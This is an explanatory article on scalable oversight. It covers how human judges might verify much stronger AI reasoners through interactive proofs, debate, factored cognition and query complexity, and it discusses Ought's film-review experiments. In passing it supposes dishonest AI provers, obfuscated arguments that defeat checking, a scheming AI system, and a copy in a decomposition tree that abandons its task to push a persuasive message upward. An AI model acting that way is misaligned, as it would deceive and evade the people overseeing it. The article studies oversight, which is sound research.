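# Can People Verify Much Stronger Reasoners by Asking Questions?

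## What it means to check an idea by asking questions

A person can test a claim they could not have worked out alone by questioning whoever makes it. They keep each question simple enough that they can judge the answer, then accept or reject the claim based on the answers. Patients do this with surgeons, and investors with fund managers. Computer scientists have studied an idealised form of it, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. Researchers in AI safety took it up because AI systems now produce plans, proofs and long arguments that their users could not produce. They call the wider problem scalable oversight, which Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* as the question of how a weak verifier can check the work of more powerful AI systems.

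If a much stronger reasoner has a correct idea, can a person always confirm it by asking simple questions? This question is too vague to answer as stated, because "confirm" and "can" could each mean several things.

### The client and the engineer

Suppose a client has ordered a footbridge, and an engineer says it will carry five hundred people. The engineer is the *prover*, the stronger reasoner who makes a claim and answers questions about it. The client is the *judge*, the human whose answers to simple questions decide the matter.

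The client, as judge, both asks and answers questions. The client asks what holds up the middle span, and the engineer replies with a drawing and a calculation. The client must then settle alone whether the beam in the drawing has the thickness used in the calculation. That small question is a *query*. (Some authors also count a single look at one place in a record as a query, so it matters which they are counting.) The *verifier* is the whole checking procedure. It determines which joints to ask about and in what order, when to stop, and when to sign. The client may carry out all of it, or a computer may run it and turn to a person only occasionally.

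A good procedure has two properties. *Completeness* means that if the bridge will carry the load and the engineer defends it honestly, the client accepts. *Soundness* means that if the bridge will not carry the load, the client rejects it with high probability, whatever the engineer replies. A procedure needs both, because a client could get perfect completeness by accepting every design, or perfect soundness by rejecting every design. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) formalizes this by requiring the verifier to accept a true claim with probability at least *c* and a false one with probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. The gap between *c* and *s* can be modest, because running the procedure several times and taking the majority verdict widens it.

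Soundness is hard to achieve because it must hold whatever the engineer replies. A client's favourite questions might expose nine in ten careless engineers but no dishonest ones, who can prepare for them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give a small example of a question that works despite such preparation. A language model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser writes down all *J* requirements the schedule must meet, then draws one at random and compares the relevant times with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict anywhere, this check fails with probability at least 1/*J*, however fluent the model is, because the recorded times overlap. Asking the model whether it is sure gives no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues use such questions to guide later checks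 but don't count them as evidence.

One failed check is enough to reject the schedule, but passing one check from a long list is little evidence that the whole schedule is right. The same is true when a client inspects only one bolt, since a bad bolt is reason to reject the work but a good one shows little about the rest.

### Three claims under one sentence

"Every correct idea can be checked with simple questions" has at least three readings, each stronger than the one before it:

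- *The existence claim*: for every correct idea there is some sequence of simple questions that would verify it.
- *The shortness claim*: that sequence is short enough to ask.
- *The novice claim*: a person who lacks the expertise can find the questions and answer them correctly.

The existence claim is empty unless "verify" includes soundness, meaning that the answers would have been different if the idea were wrong. "Is the bridge safe?" is a simple question with a correct answer, but the engineer will say yes whether or not the bridge is safe. With soundness included, the claim looks strongest in mathematics, where each step of a fully written-out proof applies a stated rule. It fails for some plain facts. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, point out that two parties cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Even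 if someone guesses correctly, no questioning will confirm it. So the existence claim can hold at most for ideas whose grounds somebody can lay out.

A proof can consist of simple checks and still be too long for a person to go through. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the AI model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that no paper came with it, only source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The code runs to 17 million lines. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days, and a single line of Lean often stands for many elementary steps. A computer has gone through all the checks, but no person could. Other proofs of the theorem may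 be shorter, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge himself suspects most of this one is unnecessary.

The novice claim can fail even when the questions are few and easy. Irving and colleagues imagine two AI agents advising a person on a holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the person may choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Anyone can understand the question "Will my passport be here by then?", but the person has forgotten that it won't be and doesn't think to ask. The answer would rule out Bali, until the other agent mentions that the passport can be expedited. A client might have the opposite problem with the bridge. They know to ask about resonance because they read in a newspaper that they should, but they can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

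The three claims also need different evidence. A theorem can settle the claims about existence and shortness for a well-defined kind of idea, but showing that people without training ask the right questions requires observing them.

### Verifying, understanding and trusting

The day after Alpöge's release, the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof. Landymore reports that mathematicians still could not follow it, so they had very little understanding of why the verified theorem is true.

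Zhang and colleagues call the corresponding aim for language models "verifiability without transparency". The user decides whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences, or steps in a derivation that supports it, without needing to see the model's internals or how it reached the answer. They favor this because a model's explanation of its own answer may leave out what actually produced it, so checking the content is safer than trusting the explanation as an account of how the model reached the answer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) goes further by studying oversight that convinces the overseer while keeping the prover's supporting evidence confidential.

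Understanding can also come without verification. A client may follow a talk on how arches carry weight and still not know whether a particular bridge has the right steel.

Trusting an idea means relying on its source. A client who signs because the engineer has a licence and forty standing bridges has checked nothing about the new bridge. This is often reasonable, and most people came to believe that the Riemann hypothesis is true in the same way, by relying on two organisations and a checking program. Checking seldom removes the need for trust, but usually moves trust onto something smaller that more people can inspect. Irving and colleagues describe a case between trust and checking, in which an amateur who watches two Go professionals play a single game can say which is probably the stronger without being able to assess the moves. The amateur has tested the players and could now trust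 the winner's advice.

### What can run out

Four resources limit any such procedure. The most obvious is the number of questions, though authors count different things. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the questions that the verifier asks a human. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the bits of a written debate that the judge must inspect. One question to a person may involve reading a whole page, so a small number of questions can still require reading many bits.

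Questions also vary in difficulty. A person can easily compare two entries in a schedule but may lack the attention, knowledge or time to verify a long proof in one pass. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person's chance of carrying out a check correctly depends on effort, mental load and expertise, and they cap the number of rounds to allow for fatigue.

The client sees less of the prover's computing effort. Answering every question about a bridge might take the engineer more work than designing it did. In 2018, Irving and colleagues set this problem aside by allowing the AI systems unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restored a limit by requiring that an honest prover be able to win without doing much more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation.

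The last limit is the judge's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues observe that each extra check guards against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the judge may make a mistake. These limits trade off against each other. Splitting a hard question into ten easy ones reduces the difficulty but increases the number of questions, and it gives the judge ten chances to make a mistake.

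### Four classes of question

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has names for some of these limits. It sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with the question's length, *n*. Polynomial growth, such as *n*² or *n*³, counts as efficient, but work that doubles with every added symbol does not.

**P** is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a given number is prime. These are the questions that a judge limited to efficient algorithms can answer without a prover.

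**NP** is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a *certificate*, a set of facts that proves the answer and that a computer can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026) use the example of Sudoku in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Finding the solution can be painstaking, but checking a completed grid takes seconds. (The theory covers grids of any size, because polynomial time describes how the checking time grows with the size of the grid.) A prover is useful here because it can find the solution, which the judge then checks.

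**coNP** is the opposite case, where every "no" has a certificate. If the answer to "Is this Sudoku impossible to solve?" is no, one completed grid proves it. If the answer is yes, the prover has no obvious certificate to give, since no single failed attempt shows that all attempts fail. Many safety claims are similar. One arrangement of people that would bring the bridge down refutes the engineer's claim that it stands under all arrangements, but no single arrangement can confirm that claim.

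**PSPACE** is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win at Go with a limited number of turns. A computer could try every line of play one after another, reusing the same memory, but this would take impractically long. In debate, two strong reasoners argue for opposite answers before a judge. Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, debate lets a judge who works only in polynomial time answer any question in PSPACE.

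P lies inside both NP and coNP, and all of them lie inside PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any two of the four differ. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026. That month, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. For questioning, the relation between NP and coNP matters at least as much. If they differ, some true claims of the form "there is no solution" have no short certificate in any format, so a prover who can only hand over evidence for checking cannot convince the checker of them.

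"Efficient" in this theory describes how the work grows as problems get larger, so an efficient method can still be impractical. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that satisfiability, the problem of whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true, takes exponential time in the worst case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility on formulas with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger formula. Irving and colleagues are similarly careful about their own theorem and call the complexity arguments "analogies only".

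### Human judgement as an oracle

A computer can check a Sudoku grid by applying its rules, but much of what people want to check has no rules that a computer can apply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the case of a long legal contract, where every passage must be right and human judgement decides what counts as right. No one can write that standard as a program, so they model human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step and whose inner workings nobody can read. The usual complexity classes have counterparts with this oracle. The counterpart of NP, for instance, is the class of problems whose solutions a person could verify through a long but polynomial series of judgements. However, some of the best-known theorems about interactive proofs fail in this model because they depend on seeing inside the computation.

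The oracle also leaves out much about people. It answers every permitted question in one step, however hard, so it doesn't model fatigue, and its answers don't depend on who is speaking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow a version whose answers vary at random, but each answer varies independently, so repeating a question averages out the noise. That version doesn't describe a person who misjudges one kind of question every time.

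More basically, as Zhang and colleagues point out, work in this tradition treats human judgements as defining what is correct. Under that definition, a judge cannot be wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore lists "good human input" as an assumption that developers would have to defend separately. In the theoretical model, the prover also has access to the oracle, which in practice means the prover is an AI system that can already predict what people would say.

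An oracle only answers questions that the verifier has chosen. A theorem about judgement oracles can therefore bear on the existence claim and the shortness claim, but it assumes that someone has already thought of the passport.

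## Breaking an idea into questions a person can answer

The obvious way to choose the questions is to split the claim into parts. A client who can't judge a whole footbridge can ask about the deck, the supports and the crowd separately, then split any question that is still too hard. The *factored cognition hypothesis* is that this works for hard thinking in general, with many people each doing a small piece and seeing little or nothing of the rest. The name comes from Ought, a non-profit that began testing the idea on volunteers in 2018.

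Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the hypothesis with a thought experiment. A person with 15 minutes and a computer can look up facts and do calculations, but can't learn enough physics to describe a field theory in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. The person then gets 100 assistants, who are copies of the person and also have 15 minutes each, but run so fast that their answers come back at once. If each assistant has 100 assistants too, there are 10,000 on the next level and a million on the one below. Ought wanted to know which tasks would remain impossible no matter how many levels it added.

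### Humans consulting humans

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, took this idea to its limit in 2016. He imagined a man called Hugh who owns a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named the arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and meant it as a precise definition of what a person would conclude after thinking with as much help as they could use. Nobody can build it, but an AI system trained to imitate Hugh could stand in for the copies.

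The arrangement works if each Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, no one ever answers it. Suppose the task is to prove a conjecture. The Hugh at the top sees that he could do it with lemmas A, B and C, and asks a different copy to prove each one. The copy working on A doesn't need to know what the conjecture is. He finds that he needs three smaller lemmas, and one of his own copies proves the first outright and sends him the proof.

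In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, one commenter guessed that ten levels of people, each with a day and ten questions, could get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people are less optimistic. That would take about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years.

### Building the tree

A *decomposition tree* has the claim at the top, its subclaims below it, and questions the judge can answer, called leaves, at the bottom. For the footbridge, the engineer might split "it will carry five hundred people" into three subclaims: the people weigh at most 50 tonnes, the deck can bear 50 tonnes, and the supports can bear the deck and the crowd. The claim about the deck splits again, eventually leading to the question of whether the beam in the drawing has the thickness used in the calculation.

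The answers then have to be put back together. At every split the judge faces an extra question: if all these subclaims are true, does the claim above them follow? In the example it doesn't. All three subclaims could be true of a bridge that shakes itself apart when five hundred people walk in step. The simplest way to combine the answers is the *weakest-link rule*, under which the judge accepts the top claim only after accepting every leaf and every split. (How easily one wrong step can overturn a conclusion differs from tree to tree, and this affects how many questions a claim needs.)

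How strong the hypothesis must be depends on who builds the tree. In a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah separates two versions. In the strong version, a human can either answer any question directly or find a good way to split it. The weak version requires only that every correct answer has a tree whose leaves and splits a human can verify, and that the human never approves a wrong answer when the subanswers are right. HCH needs the strong version because Hugh has to find the splits himself, while a judge who questions a prover needs only the weak one because the prover supplies the tree. A person could turn the weak version into the strong one by trying every possible tree, but only with unlimited time.

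The weak version is therefore the one to test for checking a stronger reasoner. The part most likely to fail is its condition about never approving a wrong answer, which is soundness applied to a single split.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In January 2020 Ought published a direct test, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and colleagues. An "expert", meaning someone who had read a whole film review, wrote a claim about it and had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then built the best case for it from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert who had also read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

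Each judge saw one step, but never the review, and gave a probability from 0% to 100%. Some judges got a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others got the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely it was, assuming all the subclaims were true. Ought compared three depths of tree. At depth 0 the judge saw only the claim, at depth 1 the claim with quotations for and against it, and at depth 2 the claim split into subclaims that had their own quotations. The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average.

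At least four people judged each step, and Ought used two settings, a percentile and a threshold, to turn their numbers into one verdict. The percentile reduced the judges' answers to a single number. For example, if four judges answered 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%. The step passed if that number exceeded the threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

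Ought prioritized precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, over recall, the share of true claims that were accepted. For each depth, it chose the settings with the highest recall among those with precision above 80%.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
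| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two extra trees.)

Judges who saw only the claim gave a median answer of 50% for true and false claims alike, and when forced to guess they got 20 of 51 right. So the arguments helped people who had not read the review tell true claims from false ones. But the procedure rejected more than half of the true claims, and the precision of 0.91 is based on eleven accepted claims, one of them false. Accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83.

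If the hypothesis is right, deeper trees should also do better, but Ought states that its results can't establish a difference between depths 1 and 2, even though some of the depth-2 judges had more text to read. The claims also weren't a fair sample, because Ought's employees wrote them with instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree.

### Why the settings mattered so much

Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, and good combinations were rare. Raising the depth-2 threshold from 23% to 29% did little harm. Using the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% seems at least as reasonable, but it cut precision to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median judgement and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim without reading it.

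The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they were generous. Their average rating was usually above 50% even for claims that the experts had written to be false, so using the average would have let many false steps through. Catching those steps required using the lowest rating, which is roughly what the 1st percentile does. With seven or eight judgements per step, the 25th percentile uses the second- or third-lowest rating instead, which was often too high. The weakest-link rule magnifies the effect of changing the percentile, because a single step that crosses the threshold can flip the verdict on the whole tree. With only 49 trees, each flip changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

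### Evidence that nobody could quote

Ought also read through the mistakes made at the 25th percentile and 50% threshold. It lists nine false claims that got through, and in eight of them the judges did not notice that a piece of evidence was missing.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. A judge who accepts all four will probably accept the claim. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims connects the excitement to the politics. The second expert had read the review and could have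 explained this in a sentence, but the rules allowed only quotations, and reviewers don't usually state what they are not excited about.

This failure occurred at the split, on the extra question of whether the claim follows from the subclaims. The judges could have caught it without knowing anything about film or China, by asking which subclaim covers the word "political". To fix this, Ought proposed letting opponents make their own claims as well as quote, but it had not tried this when it published.

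Other mistakes would be harder to repair. A false claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on two quotations, one calling the activists "rich kids" and the other "slumming brats". Details scattered through the review showed that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties (one of them had finished college). Ought puts the probability of the claim above 0.6 given the quotation alone, but below 0.1 given the full text as well. No 200-character extract from a review of perhaps 5,000 characters lowers the probability as much as the full text does.

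The same problem affected true claims. One film review has a paragraph about the small humiliations of a woman called Ruth, including a racist at work, a truck belching smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. No sentence in it praises the film, but anyone who reads the paragraph can tell that the reviewer likes it. Ambiguous or indirect evidence like this contributed to six of the procedure's twelve rejections of true claims.

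### The case against splitting

The researcher John Wentworth thinks that people are generally bad at dividing up intellectual work, and that anyone who has worked in a company knows it. His main example is a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. Because neither knows the other's field, they usually end up with a worse contract than an owner who was also an expert in contracts would. He thinks firms have no general solution to this problem, despite having had centuries and plenty of money to find one. Wentworth called his piece an uncharitable rant, and its evidence is mostly anecdotal, but the anecdotes are easy to recognise.

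He also points to an earlier experiment, from 2018, in which Ought had 103 programmers work in relay on mathematical puzzles that would each have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each programmer had ten minutes before handing the notes and code to someone new. They started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. On one puzzle, a chain of 41 people never fixed a one-line bug because nobody had time to understand enough of the program to find it. Most participants were inexperienced and the effort was spread thinly, so the experiment can't show how well a practised team would do.

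An engineer who commented on Wentworth's argument gave a reason for such results. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only by explaining things to each other until they all understand it in much the same way. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and someone working only on the laser won't think of that.

Most of this concerns doing the work, which is Shah's strong version, whereas a judge only has to check it. But the contract example also applies to checking. Even if the lawyer explains every clause correctly in plain words and the owner approves each one, the contract may still rule out something the owner plans to do next year, because the lawyer doesn't know about the plan and the owner doesn't see that the clause affects it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists lost context among the known ways decomposition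 can fail, and treats which tasks split usefully as an open question.

Some pieces are also hard to judge however small they are. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of a safety assessment that relies on an experiment with one AI system to judge whether another is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. Somebody must decide how relevant the experiment is, and experts may disagree. The paper argues that splitting is still worthwhile as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Ought's judges sometimes had trouble even with this modest requirement. In eight of the nine false claims that got past them, individual steps were themselves too complex.

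People also have knowledge they can't spell out. A fluent speaker can tell at once that two sentences contradict each other, usually without being able to say how. If no judge speaks the language, someone would have to replace that ability with a huge number of small questions about phrases and pairs of phrases. Ought itself raised this case in 2018, along with the case of a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who reaches the problem has solved dozens of easier ones and built up a feel for the subject. Strangers working in relay for 15 minutes each don't have that feel, and Ought admitted that it wasn't clear how to supply it.

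### Bigger trees and lone thinkers

Ought attributed its results to the trees being too small. It expected a depth-5 tree to handle indirect evidence that a depth-2 tree could not express. This may be right, but a deeper tree also has more steps at which a judge can go wrong, and Ought's judges were already unreliable with four steps.

Shah defends large trees against the comparison with companies. The members of a tree of AI copies all want the same thing, so there is less office politics. One well-designed way of working together serves every copy, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. The tree can also be far larger, since splitting each question in two a hundred times approximates an organisation of 2^100 members. Wentworth accepts the point about shared procedures, but size doesn't persuade him because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He adds that a large tree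 selects for messages that people feel compelled to pass on, whether or not they are true. A copy far down might ignore its task and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument persuasive enough that the other copies relay the message all the way up.

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, begins by observing that a person thinking alone also splits problems. Most people don't immediately see the answer to 12 × 17, so they work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. Someone choosing a present for a friend might think about what her hobbies are and what she has complained about lately. If all extended thought consists of posing and answering smaller questions, then splitting can't be what makes HCH weaker than a single person who thinks for a century.

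But Harth does think HCH is weaker. The lone thinker goes back and forth between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer improves the next question. Harth models this by letting every answer add a fixed fraction *c* to the progress made so far, so that after *t* questions progress has grown by a factor of (1 + *c*)^*t*. With *c* = 0.1, someone who has time for fifty questions multiplies their progress by about 117. Someone who gains only a thousandth as much from each question, but asks a million, multiplies it by more than 10^43. Harth says the model is crude, but it shows why a short working life is such a handicap. The members of a tree must also put everything they learn into words, so skills that come from long practice never reach the next person.

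Both handicaps affect people who must find the split themselves. Harth is much more hopeful about judges who are given a finished one. His example is a proof from linear algebra. The theorem is that *T*² + *T* + *I* is never nilpotent when *T* is a linear operator on seven-dimensional real space. An operator is nilpotent if some power of it is zero. Because seven is odd, there must be a real number λ and a nonzero vector *v* with *Tv* = λ*v*. Applying *T*² + *T* + *I* to *v* multiplies it by λ² + λ + 1, which equals (λ + ½)² + ¾ and is therefore always positive. Applying the operator repeatedly can therefore never turn *v* into zero.

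Harth splits this proof into seven claims. A judge who has never heard of a vector space can still use school algebra to check that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾. By his count, only two of the claims require an explanation of the field's own concepts. One of these is the last claim, that the other six together prove the theorem, so a judge who doesn't know what "nilpotent" means can check most of the proof but can't tell what it proves.

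### Deutsch on what people can understand

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, would say that such a judge can learn. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he argues that people can understand anything that can be explained at all. Brains, like computers, can in principle run any program. A mind that lacks only speed or memory can add more of both, as people have long done with pencil and paper. Deutsch thinks that claiming other beings could understand some truths that humans could not, whatever aids they used, is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

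If Deutsch is right, people can in principle understand any correct explanation. This gives the existence claim considerable support but the other two claims very little, because a judge with only an afternoon lacks speed and memory. Deutsch told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *David Deutsch* that some route-planning problems would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. He also accepts that learning can take a long time. A person who doesn't think in terms of logic would have to learn a civilisation's language and much else about it before understanding quantum computers. Handing the work to a faster machine recreates the situation of the Riemann proof, in which a computer has gone through every step but people have not.

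Commenters on the passage question whether following steps amounts to understanding. One writes that with enough paper and time he could compute an enormous value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, without grasping the result. Another says he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic in kindergarten without any idea what they were for. A judge can confirm a result without understanding it, so this objection matters less for verification than it seems to. Understanding does matter at the top of the tree of questions, where someone has to recognise that what was proved is what they asked about.

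### Short for a machine, long for a person

If every idea does split into steps a person can judge, how many steps would there be? *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which extends Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model of debate, starts from the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a simple idealised computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement is a computation, and so is whatever an AI system does. On this view, an AI's reasoning can always be put in a form that people can judge, and that form is at most polynomially longer than the original.

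A version of the AI's argument that a human could judge can be only polynomially longer than the original and still be far too long to check. The post models the AI's trained intuition as a second oracle, which answers some questions that the human oracle can't. A program can replace each of these answers with a series of steps that a human could judge, but this lengthens the argument. If the AI's argument has a million steps and each expands into a million human ones, the full version has a trillion, and a person who checked one every second without sleeping would need about 32,000 years. The post suggests that such an expansion could occur because a language model may compress an enormous body of text into a quick rule of thumb during training, and a justification for the rule that a human could judge could be as long as the text.

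One response is to send people only some of the subtasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes schemes in which AI models handle the subtasks they are confident about and people handle the rest. This saves labour, but people never see the subtasks on which a model is confident and wrong.

Another approach is to expand only the disputed step of an argument, then the disputed step within that expansion, and so on. If each step expands into a thousand and there are four levels, this requires writing about four thousand steps instead of a trillion. It works only if someone knows which step to dispute, and in an obfuscated argument nobody knows that.

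Mathematics has a more extreme case, in which the growth is not polynomial. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that adding axioms to a system can shorten some proofs enormously. One example is the sentence "This statement cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic in fewer than a googolplex symbols", where Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers and a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true and Peano arithmetic can prove it, but only with a proof at least that long. A somewhat stronger system proves it in a few lines. The longer proof consists entirely of simple steps, but a judge who insists on the weaker axioms will never finish reading it. To use the short proof, the judge must first find reasons to accept the stronger system. In ordinary study, new concepts often shorten arguments in a similar way for people who have taken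 the time to learn them.

All of this assumes that the AI's advantage is in computing. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the advantage more likely comes from facts about the world that the AI has learned and people haven't, and splitting a question can't supply a missing fact. If the engineer's confidence comes from how ten thousand other bridges have aged, the questions at the bottom of the tree are about inspection records, which the client must either go through or take somebody's word for.

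## How many questions a claim needs

Suppose the client decides to check the bridge's inspection records. There are 1,000, one for each part, and each shows whether that part passed. The client can open any record and read it correctly, but nobody suggests which ones to open. The number of records the client must read depends on what the engineer claims about them.

Computer scientists study this problem under the name *query complexity*. They treat the records as a row of *n* entries, each 0 or 1, and the claim as a rule *f* that assigns "true" or "false" to the whole row. Each query reveals one entry. They count only queries, so the judge may think as long as they like between them.

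### What *k* answers can tell apart

A yes-or-no answer has two possible values, so *k* answers can form at most 2^*k* patterns. If there are more than 2^*k* possibilities, at least two produce the same pattern and the judge can't tell them apart. Ten questions can separate at most 1,024 possibilities, and twenty about a million. The same limit holds if the judge chooses each question based on earlier answers. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, describe such questioning as a binary tree, which has at most 2^*k* endpoints after *k* levels of questions.

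This *information bound* is a minimum, and the number of questions actually needed is often much higher. Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 parts is faulty. Ten questions would be enough if the client could ask whether the faulty part is among the first 500, then keep halving the range. But each look reads only one record, so the client may need 999 looks.

A prover could answer the halving questions. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie that can only point people to ordinary evidence, such as the location of the missing Malaysia Airlines Flight 370. He notes that a genie giving "hotter" and "colder" hints would be about as useful, because of binary search. People don't have to trust the hints, because they can check whether the wreck is where the hints lead. Aaronson adds that if the genie can't produce any evidence, people learn that none exists, but this requires trusting the genie,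 because a dishonest one could withhold evidence.

A claim that is either true or false has only two possibilities, so the information bound is just one question, and "Is the bridge safe?" would satisfy it. We need a different measure to find out how many looks the client must actually take.

### Decision trees and certificates

A *decision tree* is a complete plan for looking things up. It fixes which entry to read first, which to read next after each possible answer, and what to conclude at the end. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Decision Trees*, define the *decision-tree complexity* of a claim, D(*f*), as the number of entries that the best plan reads on the record that is worst for it:

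D(*f*) = min over plans *T* of (max over records *x* of the number of entries *T* reads on *x*).

If three inspectors vote on a design and the majority decides, the client can ask two of them and stop if they agree. If they disagree, the client must ask the third, so D(*f*) is 3. Asking in a random order lowers the average number of questions for a split vote to 8/3, because the first two inspectors agree one time in three.

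A client can sometimes ask far fewer questions by choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose ten entries together give the position of one entry among 1,024 others, and the claim concerns only that entry. The client reads the ten entries and then the one they point to, for a total of 11 questions. A client who had to choose all the questions in advance would need 1,034.

A certificate is a set of entries that settles the claim whatever the other entries contain. The *certificate complexity* C(*f*) is the size of the smallest certificate, again for the worst record. It measures how much the client must read when told where to look, so it is never larger than D(*f*).

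The claim "some part is faulty" has a certificate of size one, the record of a faulty part. The claim "no part is faulty" needs all 1,000 records as its certificate, because any unread record could be that of a faulty part. Arora and Barak show that any plan for finding the answer must read every record in the worst case. They imagine an adversary who fills in each record only when the client opens it, and who writes "passed" in the first 999. The client still doesn't know the answer, because the adversary can fill in the last record either way. A prover who points to the right record can therefore reduce the number the client must read from 1,000 to one if there is a fault, but can't reduce it at all if there isn't.

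The gap between the two sides is sometimes smaller. Among 100 towns, there are 4,950 pairs that a road might join. To show that people can drive from any town to any other, a prover needs to point to only 99 roads. To show that they can't, the prover must divide the towns into two groups and show that no road connects the groups, which can require checking 2,500 pairs. Without a prover, a client may have to check all 4,950.

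Some claims have fairly short certificates whether they are true or false. Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026) use a rule of this kind in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions*. It can be illustrated with a bridge that has 20 spans and ten inspection sheets per span, where every span needs at least one signed sheet. If the bridge meets the rule, one signed sheet from each span proves it, so the client reads 20 sheets. If it doesn't, the ten unsigned sheets from a single span prove that. A client who isn't told which sheets to read may have to read all 200.

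Arora and Barak prove that the saving can't be much larger than this when both answers have short certificates, because D(*f*) is at most C(*f*)². Any certificate for "true" must conflict with any certificate for "false" on at least one entry, since otherwise a single record could contain both. So suppose the client reads every entry in one possible certificate for "false", such as all ten sheets for the first span. Either this settles the answer, or the client has now read at least one entry from every possible certificate for "true". Each further round leaves those certificates with fewer unread entries, so the client needs at most C(*f*) rounds of at most C(*f*) looks each. A prover therefore saves the most when only one of the two answers has a short certificate.

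This theorem holds because the model counts questions but not the thinking done between them. Arora and Barak compare short certificates for "true" with NP, short certificates for "false" with coNP, and small decision trees with P. By that analogy, the theorem corresponds to P = NP ∩ coNP, which nobody has proved for ordinary computation.

### The best move in chess

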